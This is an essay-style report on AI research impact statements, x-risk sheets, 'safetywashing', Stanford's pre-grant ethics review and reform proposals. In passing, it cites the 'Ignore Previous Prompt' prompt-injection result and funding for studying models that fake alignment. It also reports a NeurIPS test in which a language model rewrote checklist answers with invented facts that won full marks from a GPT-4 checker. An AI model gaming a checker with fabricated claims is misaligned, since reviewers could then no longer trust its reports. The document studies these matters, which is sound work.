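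Conferences had asked authors for impact statements since 2020 without paying for good ones, so $50,000 in prize money was a real change. The prize may have prompted the two sheets from outside Hendrycks's group, which appeared in November 2022 and in 2023. If so, it produced very few sheets that are still easy to find. Authors could compete just as well with an ordinary discussion instead of a sheet, so counting sheets would understate how many people wrote an analysis.

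Two of the best-paper winners publicised their awards. Oxford's Department of Computer Science reported one for a paper by Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse and others on penalties that discourage AI agents from causing side effects while completing a task (*Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*). *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) won another for showing that simple handwritten inputs could make GPT-3 abandon its instructions or reveal them. It is much harder to find out who won the prizes for risk analysis, or what their analyses looked like. New authors would have learned a lot from analyses that independent judges chose for prizes.

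The Center for AI Safety later ran SafeBench, a competition for safety benchmarks with $250,000 in prizes. According to the *SafeBench Competition Announcement* (2024), entries "must clearly delineate safety and capabilities". Entrants could submit a paper or a write-up with their source code. This seems to be the closest a funder has come to making question 9 a condition of payment, though entrants applied the idea behind the question without having to fill in the x-risk sheet. The requirement suits benchmarks well because judges can compare models' scores.

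### Where the word "safetywashing" came from

Less than a month after Hendrycks and Mazeika published their guide, Adam Scholl (2022) proposed the name "safetywashing" for the problem the capabilities questions were meant to catch. His post, *Safetywashing*, appeared on LessWrong, a web forum where many members worry about existential risk from AI. He modelled the word on "greenwashing", in which companies misleadingly present themselves as environmentally friendly. One of his examples was the oil company Chevron, which spent little on maintaining its two-acre butterfly preserve in California but many millions on advertisements about it.

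Scholl thought that greenwashing often does some good. He guessed that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels help the environment slightly, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care. He expected safetywashing to increase as AI alignment attracted more money and attention, since more people would gain from presenting their projects as alignment work. He thought it had already begun, and pointed to a new company that was training models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood it, the company argued that the work would involve collecting feedback about people's preferences. He guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but admitted that he knew only what was on its website.

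Scholl may not have been the first to use the word "safety-washing". He had searched LessWrong and Google before posting and found little, but one commenter remembered hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack. His post evidently helped the word spread, and other writers were still linking to it in March 2026. The word's meaning has also widened. Scholl used it to describe how companies and people present themselves, and in 2024 Ren and colleagues applied it to benchmarks that reward general capability.

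Another commenter warned that people who sincerely care about AI safety can convince themselves that they are contributing when they are not. The commenter had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, and had come to think that the reasons for expecting this work to make AI safe were weak. Many colleagues seemed to be making the same mistake, justifying their jobs by indirect benefits such as building the field or creating better norms. The commenter wanted people to be very sceptical of work whose direct effects were unpromising.

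This is an objection to the sheet's question 3, which gives authors credit for diffuse effects. An employee of Hendrycks replied that indirect effects are often very large, and gave the example of a billionaire who was funding safety research after starting a cryptocurrency exchange. The billionaire was presumably Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. The example shows that indirect effects can be large, but also that they can be hard to predict a few months ahead.

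### Would the form help or make things worse?

Hendrycks replied to Scholl's post by recommending the x-risk sheet. He wrote that researchers who filled one in would have to explain their thinking and collect evidence that they were "not just advancing capabilities". He added that his team now included sheets in its papers, and linked to one from a paper it had posted the day before.

One critic was unimpressed by that sheet, which reminded them of the safety questionnaires that psychology students had to complete before running a study. Most students did what they had wanted to do anyway and adjusted their answers just before the deadline. The critic quoted the sheet's overview, which said that automated forecasting could help settle questions of fact that influence political leaders and so help humanity cope with the turbulence that AI creates. The critic thought that someone reasoning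 this abstractly could argue that almost any AI paper reduced existential risk, whether or not it did. If many researchers used the sheets, the critic argued, people with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to claim that their work helped, and safetywashing would increase.

The critic also knew the subject, having spent about two years building a platform where top forecasters worked on questions about AI. They had stopped because they came to believe the work did not matter much for alignment.

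Hendrycks's employee, who noted that Hendrycks had not reviewed the reply, agreed that people would exploit questionnaires but said they were more likely to exploit social influence, blog posts and vagueness. Without the sheet, the forecasting team could still have told funders that the paper was relevant to safety, with a different explanation for each audience, and the critic would have had no written claim to attack. The sheet also makes anyone whose paper is mostly about capabilities either admit it or construct "a contorted and falsifiable argument". Because everyone answers the same questions, critics can challenge the points that authors would prefer to leave out.

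The two agreed on one important point, the sheet's scope. The employee would have worried if every conference had adopted it, and wanted it only for papers that claimed to be about AI safety or sought safety funding. Those authors already claim a connection to safety, so the form would not push anyone to discuss it for the first time.

The critic's comparison with student questionnaires fits what happened at NeurIPS better than the employee's reply does. Most NeurIPS authors wrote their compulsory statements quickly, and most stopped once the conference relaxed the rule. But the objection is mainly to compulsory forms, and the x-risk sheet never became one. So few people used it that it can't have produced much empty talk about safety, and it can't have exposed much either. The employee's defence depends on reviewers and funders reading the answers and disputing them, and the critic's comment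 is the only detailed public challenge to an individual sheet that is easy to find. The critic made it unasked, within days of the paper's appearance, which suggests that written answers do attract useful criticism when somebody reads them.

### The forecasting paper as a test

Zou and colleagues tested whether language models could forecast events as well as people. Their dataset, Autocast, contains 6,707 questions from three forecasting tournaments, on subjects such as elections, the economy and the pandemic. Many of the events had already happened, so a model could have reproduced known answers instead of forecasting. To prevent this, the team gave each model only news articles published before the question closed, drawn from a dated collection of more than 200 gigabytes.

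The models did badly. On true-or-false questions, the best got 65% right, compared with 92% for the combined forecasts of the tournaments' human participants and 50% for guessing. Models did better when they were larger and when they retrieved relevant news. With ten articles per question, the combined score for all question types rose from 33.5 for a model with 0.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 40.6 for one with 2.8 billion. The human crowd scored 82.5.

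The critic quoted only the overview, which is the vaguest answer in the sheet. It would suit almost any tool that helps people establish facts, including a search engine, and by that standard it is boilerplate. Other answers are much more specific. Under question 4, Zou and colleagues suggest that better forecasts could help political leaders avoid situations that might start a large war. Under question 9, they call the relation between forecasting and general capabilities "currently unclear" and recommend engineering better forecasting systems instead of improving models' general representations. If capability gains still proved hard to avoid, they write, "we would suggest that safety researchers stop working on this problem".

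None of the other five sheets seems to contain such a clear condition for giving up. The answer is also odd in the example Hendrycks had offered. He had just said that sheets would make researchers collect evidence that they were not merely advancing capabilities, but the authors admitted they had none.

Zou and colleagues argued from human psychology that forecasting is probably a specific skill, because IQ hardly predicts forecasting ability at the extremes. This inference is weak because people who all have very high IQs differ little in IQ, and such small differences can't predict much of anything, just as height predicts little about which professional basketball players score most. They conceded in the sheet that IQ does predict forecasting ability to some extent across the whole range. They ticked box 12 because the work assists research on general prediction, and they quoted the AI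 researcher Yann LeCun's view that prediction is the essence of intelligence.

Their closing notes contain stronger objections to the paper than the critic's. Forecasting tournaments refine the probabilities of events people already have in mind, while existential risks may come from possibilities nobody has considered. Nobody knows how to test forecasts of events with a probability below about 1%, since checking them would take far too long. Leaders might wait for a reliable forecast when they should act, or treat a 3% chance as no chance. These are good reasons to doubt that automated forecasting would do much about extinction, and the authors published them in a form meant to explain how the work helps.

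Despite the reservations, the ML Safety Newsletter announced a competition built around Autocast with $625,000 in prizes, more than twelve times the amount for risk analyses at the workshop. The announcement presents forecasting as a way to help institutions make better decisions and does not repeat the warning about capabilities.

By 2026, forecasting looks more like another use of general-purpose AI than a separate safety technology. In 2022, Zou and colleagues had to build a system that searched a news archive and train it on past questions. Now anyone can ask a general assistant for a probability, and it can search the web, read many articles and reason about what it finds. Developers improved these abilities mostly for other reasons. The 2022 results already suggested that general progress would improve forecasting, since larger models with access to the news made better forecasts.

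This weakens the case for safety researchers to work on forecasting, because general progress was likely to improve it without them. It does not show that their work made AI more capable, which is the possibility their condition addressed. The benefit they hoped for also remains possible, since a forecast from a general assistant could help a government avoid a war just as well as one from a specialised system. That would depend on leaders consulting the forecast and understanding its limits, which accuracy scores cannot measure.

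The employee was therefore right on the narrow point. The sheet gave readers something definite to check, and a reader can still check it four years later. But Zou and colleagues didn't say how they would measure the capability gains that would make them stop, or set a date for reviewing the question, so nobody can tell whether their condition has been met.

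## What would make such statements change research?

The forecasting paper specified when safety researchers should stop working on the problem, but nobody had the job of checking. Impact statements have a similar weakness, since authors usually write them after the experiments are over and nobody with power over the project reads them again. Most proposed reforms would have authors write statements earlier, have better-informed people read them, or attach some consequence for the author. Critics of the requirement would rather drop it.

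### A discussion before the grant

Stanford University has tried the most direct remedy for considering harms too late. Since 2020, researchers who win a grant from its AI institute have had to discuss their project's possible harms with a panel of colleagues before they receive the money. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the first year of this Ethics and Society Review, which they designed and ran.

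Applicants attach a statement of at least a page to their proposal. They first describe risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how they will apply those principles in the design of their own project. Bernstein and colleagues added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

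The institute judges the proposals on merit and sends the panel those it wants to fund. At least two panel members read each one, including one from outside the project's field. They rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. Some applicants only receive comments, while others must reply, and the exchange continues until the panel is satisfied. The panel can recommend against funding as a last resort, but the institute makes the final decision.

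In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. It asked for a reply from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. For one large project, which planned to build AI tutors, the panel pointed out that a tutor rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on those least likely to drop out. It also asked whether the research would be used to justify replacing teachers. The team committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, testing them with diverse groups and consulting experts on educational equity. If these concerns had first been raised at the conference stage, the team could only have written a paragraph about them.

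Some exchanges achieved less. Researchers developing a sensor for stress at work acknowledged that oppressive employers could misuse it. The panel asked for specific design features to address this, but the team ended up promising to explain the sensor's privacy protections in all its papers.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 small projects, and 23 replied. Overall, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project. Among those who'd had to reply to the panel, 67% said so. Interviews with 16 researchers give a more modest picture:

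| Effect on the project's design | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| A concrete change | 4 |
| None they could name so early, but they expected some influence | 6 |
| No change | 5 |
| Possible in principle, but they had already collected the data | 1 |

One of the four was considering making privacy the main research question of a project on well-being in buildings. No published account attributes a change of that size to a conference's impact statement. Nearly every conference author is in the same position as the interviewee who had already collected the data.

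The 58% is weaker evidence than it appears. Bernstein and colleagues did not know what the researchers would have done without the review, and a few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of it. If none of the 12 who did not answer the survey had changed anything, the share would be about 38%. That would still be more than twice the 17% of resubmitted papers in which Nishi and colleagues found a relevant change, though the Stanford figure is self-reported.

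Early timing can't be the whole explanation, because the British nanoscience applicants also wrote about risks before starting work, and they mostly discussed laboratory safety. Stanford's applicants got responses from readers, who raised an issue the applicants had missed on 26 of the 35 small projects. The applicants also knew in advance that colleagues would read the statement. One engineer said the team did not want "to be embarrassed by not having thought about obvious downstream harms", and suggested they had spent two hours thinking up bad uses of the technology. Most NeurIPS authors surveyed in 2020 spent less time than that, but not enormously less.

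According to Stanford HAI (2024), by November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth over $67 million. In a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), scholars involved in the review reported that bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. Loss of control over AI was not among the seven risks they listed as most common. They gave no newer figure for how many projects had changed.

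The process takes a lot of experts' time. Two readers for each of the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 would mean more than 43,000 readings. A funder can manage this more easily because it first rejects the proposals it doesn't want. But it can't require reviews of research that a company pays for itself. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a similar review before granting some other scarce resource, such as permission to hire.

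Early review has precedents among public funders. Applicants to Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme for 2014 to 2020, completed an ethics self-assessment. The funder then checked every proposal it was considering for funding and sent many to at least two outside experts, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Countries could also use their existing ethics committees. Under US rules, institutional review boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying research, but this is unusual. *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024) surveyed 22 countries and found that eight require their committees to consider implications for society, 13 permit it and only the United States prohibits it.

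In 2024 the NSF asked the public how it could build ethical, social, safety and security considerations into its reviews. The Stanford scholars replied that it should extend its "broader impacts" section to cover harms and add one or two suitable reviewers to a panel instead of creating a separate process.

Conferences cannot withhold funding, but they could ask about ethics earlier. Nishi and colleagues suggest that authors submit their plans for ethics review before they can submit a full paper. Reviewers could then question how a team intends to collect data. However, authors would have to commit to plans months ahead in a field where projects often change direction within weeks, and conferences would need another round of reviewing. Barnett and colleagues propose a much less demanding version, in which authors submit the ethics statement with the abstract, a week before the paper. That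 might prevent some careless last-minute writing, but a week is too short to redesign an experiment.

### Ethics flags that follow a paper

Once a conference rejects a paper, the reviewers lose any influence over what the authors do next. Nishi and colleagues therefore propose requiring authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, which category of ethical concern the reviewers raised and whether the authors changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would assess the answer. The ordinary reviewers and area chairs would not learn the earlier scores, verdict or venue.

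The case for making authors account for earlier ethics flags is strong in theory, because new reviewers will often miss the old problem. The two NeurIPS committees that assessed the same submissions in 2021 rarely flagged the same papers. An author who ignores an ethics flag and submits elsewhere therefore has a good chance of never hearing about it again. The requirement would also give authors less reason to make promises to reviewers that they don't intend to keep.

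However, no conference seems to have tried it, and it may have a drawback because flags are inconsistent. Some come from a single reviewer who has misunderstood the paper, and under this rule the authors would have to keep dealing with that mistake. Letting them dispute the concern helps, but they would still have to go through another ethics review.

Enforcement is also difficult. ICLR publishes rejected submissions with their reviews, so anyone can look up an old flag. NeurIPS and ICML publish a rejected paper only if its authors agree. Unless the conferences share their records, honest authors will face extra scrutiny that dishonest ones can avoid by saying nothing. There would also be many cases, since ICLR's reviewers alone flagged 1,100 submissions in 2026.

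### Guidance and rewards

Prunkl and colleagues wanted conferences to explain what the statements were for, how reviewers would assess them and what a good one looked like. They also recommended training, example statements and a pool of ethics experts for authors to consult. Ashurst and colleagues reached similar conclusions after studying the 2020 statements. They thought the process had in many ways encouraged minimal effort, and they advised conferences to ask separately about reproducibility, the treatment of people who supply data, and later effects on society. They also warned against judging the idea on one year in which authors had little notice or guidance.

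Stanford's experience offers some evidence that guidance works. Researchers there planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. Working through the examples in the statement template made them realise that someone could use the algorithm to identify and develop poisons. They consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing advice inadequate and went back to the panel, which began developing a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

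Guidance costs little, but authors can copy it. The Stanford interviewees wanted more specific prompts, and one complained that the open question amounted to asking researchers to "poke holes in your own story". Another feared that statements would become "template-y". It helps to ask for something that only the author can supply. For instance, Barnett and colleagues suggest that anyone who trains a model should estimate the electricity it used:

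energy = number of processors × power of each × hours of training

Eight processors drawing 700 watts each for 100 hours would use 560 kilowatt-hours. An author can't copy that figure from another paper, but calculating it after the training run doesn't save any electricity.

Rewards are harder to arrange. Prunkl and colleagues proposed prizes, encouragement to cite good impact statements, and a role for the statements in peer review. The 2022 workshop prizes offered $50,000 for analyses of catastrophic risk and seem to have produced very few x-risk sheets. Giving statements weight in acceptance decisions would probably attract authors' attention, but it requires reviewers who can tell good statements from bad ones. In 2021, even the specialist ethics reviewers disagreed on about a quarter of the papers that two of them read.

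Prunkl and colleagues also recognised that researchers and their employers may fear legal or political trouble if they describe a risk candidly. They asked the community to look for ways to reduce the likelihood of such trouble, but did not propose one. Prizes will not help much here, because an award doesn't address a company's legal concerns.

Barnett and colleagues want music and audio conferences to require an ethics page and to publish example statements in the call for papers. They also want NeurIPS to reconsider its checklist, which they think teaches researchers that ethics is bureaucracy. Their findings on the compulsory statements at NIME give little support to requiring a page. Nearly all NIME authors complied, but most kept to the topics in the guidelines, so a compulsory page would need better questions as well as more space.

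### Citing the critics

Jessica Hullman, who had worked with Nanayakkara on the study of the 2020 statements, made a different proposal in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*. Authors would discuss impacts in the related work section and cite scholars who have studied the harms of similar technology. They would add their own view only where they thought that scholarship had left something out.

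This would address several weaknesses. Machine learning researchers have little training in predicting social consequences, but they all know how to find and cite earlier work. A critic of face recognition has less reason to play down its dangers than someone who has just built such a system. Authors also know roughly what happens if they leave out an important reference, but the standard for an impact statement is unclear. Hullman added that some people write the related-work section early, so they might notice a problem in time to address it, though she doubted this would make much difference in many cases.

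A commenter on the post predicted large-scale "citation manufacturing". Authors close to a deadline would cite any critical paper they could find, and scholars would rush to write the standard critique of each popular method so that thousands of others would have to cite it. Old critiques would keep collecting citations after better ones had appeared, which the commenter thought was already happening. The commenter argued that vacuous citations are worse than vacuous statements, which only waste time, because citations reward whoever is cited.

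Hullman conceded that the rule could create its own industry but was less pessimistic, because low-risk papers could presumably still skip the subject. She added that an experiment could test her main hypothesis, that authors would find this version easier and write better statements. The objection seems serious mainly for a universal rule. If only papers with an obvious route to harm had to cite critics, relevant criticism would usually exist, and there would be less opportunity for citation farming.

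### An AI assistant for the checklist

Conferences don't have enough people to read every statement carefully, so software is an obvious substitute. NeurIPS tested it in 2024 with authors who volunteered. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* describes the experiment. For each of the 15 checklist questions, the organisers gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, the whole paper, the question, the authors' answer and the official guidelines, and the model returned comments and a score. Reviewers never saw the results.

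Authors submitted 184 different papers to the assistant, making 234 submissions in total. Of the 63 people who answered surveys before and after using it, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change something, though they were less enthusiastic than in the first survey. Among 52 written complaints, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 about excessive strictness. In one case, the assistant asked for details of the experimental setup when the paper contained a thought experiment. It also told every author to improve at least eight of the 15 answers, so receiving such a warning wasn't very informative.

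The changes were mostly to the wording. Of the 35 responses that described a planned change, 14 mentioned fuller justifications on the checklist and six mentioned more detail about experiments, data or computing. Authors rewrote at least one justification for 39 of the 40 papers they submitted twice, and more than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Three authors changed their answer on societal impact from "not applicable" to "yes". They may have added a discussion of impact to the paper or noticed one that was already there.

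The organisers also tested how easily authors could cheat if a conference used the assistant to police the checklist. They had a second language model rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's comments, without changing the papers. After three attempts, average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the gains came from invented facts. For example, the assistant gave full marks to a description of hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and to a placeholder web address for the code.

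Impact is also one of the harder questions for a model to check. For a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers*, Wielinga (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash fill in the checklist for about 80 NeurIPS papers from 2024. The model sorted 20 papers into empirical, theoretical and mixed without a mistake, and it did well on questions about claims and experimental settings. On broader impacts, it matched the human answers only about 65% of the time, against a target of 85%. Only the question on licences for existing data and code was clearly worse, at 47%.

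The model often answered "no" because a paper had no section called "Broader Impacts", even when the paper discussed effects on society elsewhere. NeurIPS tells authors that they don't need such a section, so a conference that relied on this kind of checker would in effect require one. Stronger models now exist and would probably make fewer such mistakes. But the human annotators also agreed less on this question, so part of the difficulty is that people have no shared standard for what counts as a discussion of impact.

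An AI assistant could help an author the way Stanford's panel did, by pointing out a harm she had missed. This would work best at the planning stage, when she has no checklist to fill in or score to raise. Nobody has yet tested a model in that role at a conference, and an author can ignore a model much more easily than a colleague who has a say over her grant.

### What funders of safety research ask

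Funders that want to reduce catastrophic risk could ask applicants the x-risk sheet's questions and reject those who answer badly. Several recent calls for proposals make relevance to such risks a condition of funding, or at least the stated aim.

In 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, sought proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. It listed 21 research areas, including the study of models that only pretend to be aligned, and first asked applicants for a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on evaluating AI capabilities lists "relevance to global catastrophic risk" as the first criterion that any new benchmark must meet. Coefficient Giving rejects AI governance proposals unless the work is likely to matter a great deal for "global catastrophic risks from AI".

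Other funders word it more loosely. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* seeks projects in areas such as security and safe multi-agent systems "to reduce the risk of catastrophic outcomes". Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, invited proposals in 2026 for technical research that helps people "understand, predict, and control risks" from the most advanced AI systems and deploy them in a trustworthy way, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. It also manages a joint $10 million call on the safety of interacting AI systems, which offers up to $1 million per project, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*.

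These conditions are worded mostly in terms of subject matter. But a benchmark for dangerous abilities can be highly relevant to catastrophe and still help developers make their agents more capable. The clearest case of a funder asking about this problem is the 2024 SafeBench competition, which told entrants to distinguish safety from capabilities.

Open Philanthropy asked applicants for 300 words, nearly twice the length of the average NeurIPS statement in 2020. These applications probably influence research much more than the NeurIPS statements, because the funder can reject a project before it starts. The money itself may matter even more, since it can draw researchers into one of the 21 areas from other work. But a researcher can also redescribe her existing project in the funder's vocabulary, which would be a form of safetywashing. No funder appears to have published an evaluation that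 distinguishes these cases, for example by comparing what successful applicants and narrowly rejected ones worked on afterwards.

### The case for dropping the requirement

The first argument against compulsory statements is that authors may lack the expertise to write them well. Prunkl and colleagues, who supported the experiment, acknowledged that even social scientists and ethicists who specialise in technology find its effects hard to predict. Requiring computer scientists to write about these effects may also suggest that the subject needs no expertise, since nobody would expect an ethicist to add a paragraph on which definitions of fairness a computer can calculate efficiently.

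Reviewers are no better prepared than authors, since they are mostly the same people. Many authors also dismiss the question, and *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise* found that they did so even in checklists that were going to be public.

The time spent on statements also adds up. If one person spent an hour on the statement for each of the 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS in 2025, the total would be about eleven years of full-time work. An hour is little for a team that has spent months on a paper. But if a Stanford-style discussion takes 20 hours of the participants' combined time, the same total would cover more than a thousand discussions, over six times as many as Stanford held in its first five years.

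Hecht and colleagues hoped to influence researchers who were mostly decent people but hadn't thought about the impact of their work. One of Hullman's commenters observed that requirements like this mostly burden people who would never have pursued dangerous research, while bad actors comply only on paper. That is true of bad actors, but they were not the main group the proposal was meant to influence.

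Dropping the requirement would reduce how much authors write about impacts, as the sharp fall in 2021 showed. The loss would be greatest for work that could lead directly to harm, where an author knows things about her method that a regulator doesn't. This is a reason to narrow the rule instead. Conferences could exempt theory and general methods and ask more of other papers, much as Hendrycks's employee wanted x-risk sheets only from papers that claimed to be about safety. They could also abolish statements and keep ethics review, since reviewers can flag a dangerous dataset even if its creators wrote nothing about the danger.

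The commenter who warned about manufactured citations thought the statements probably had no effect, and suggested testing this by letting a random half of NeurIPS papers omit them and comparing the papers' impacts a year later. The conference would have to assign people to the two halves many months ahead, because a team that learned its assignment at submission couldn't change its finished project. It would also have to assign groups of frequent co-authors together, or the same researcher could end up in both halves. People comparing the papers would have to look at methods, data and choice of topic, because the statements would reveal who had written one.

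NeurIPS now receives more than 20,000 submissions a year, enough to test experimentally whether requiring impact statements changes research. Suppose 2% of papers without a requirement include a real safeguard against some harm, and the requirement doubles that to 4%. By a standard power calculation, an experiment with about 1,140 papers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Putting co-authors in the same group would require more papers, but NeurIPS would still have enough.
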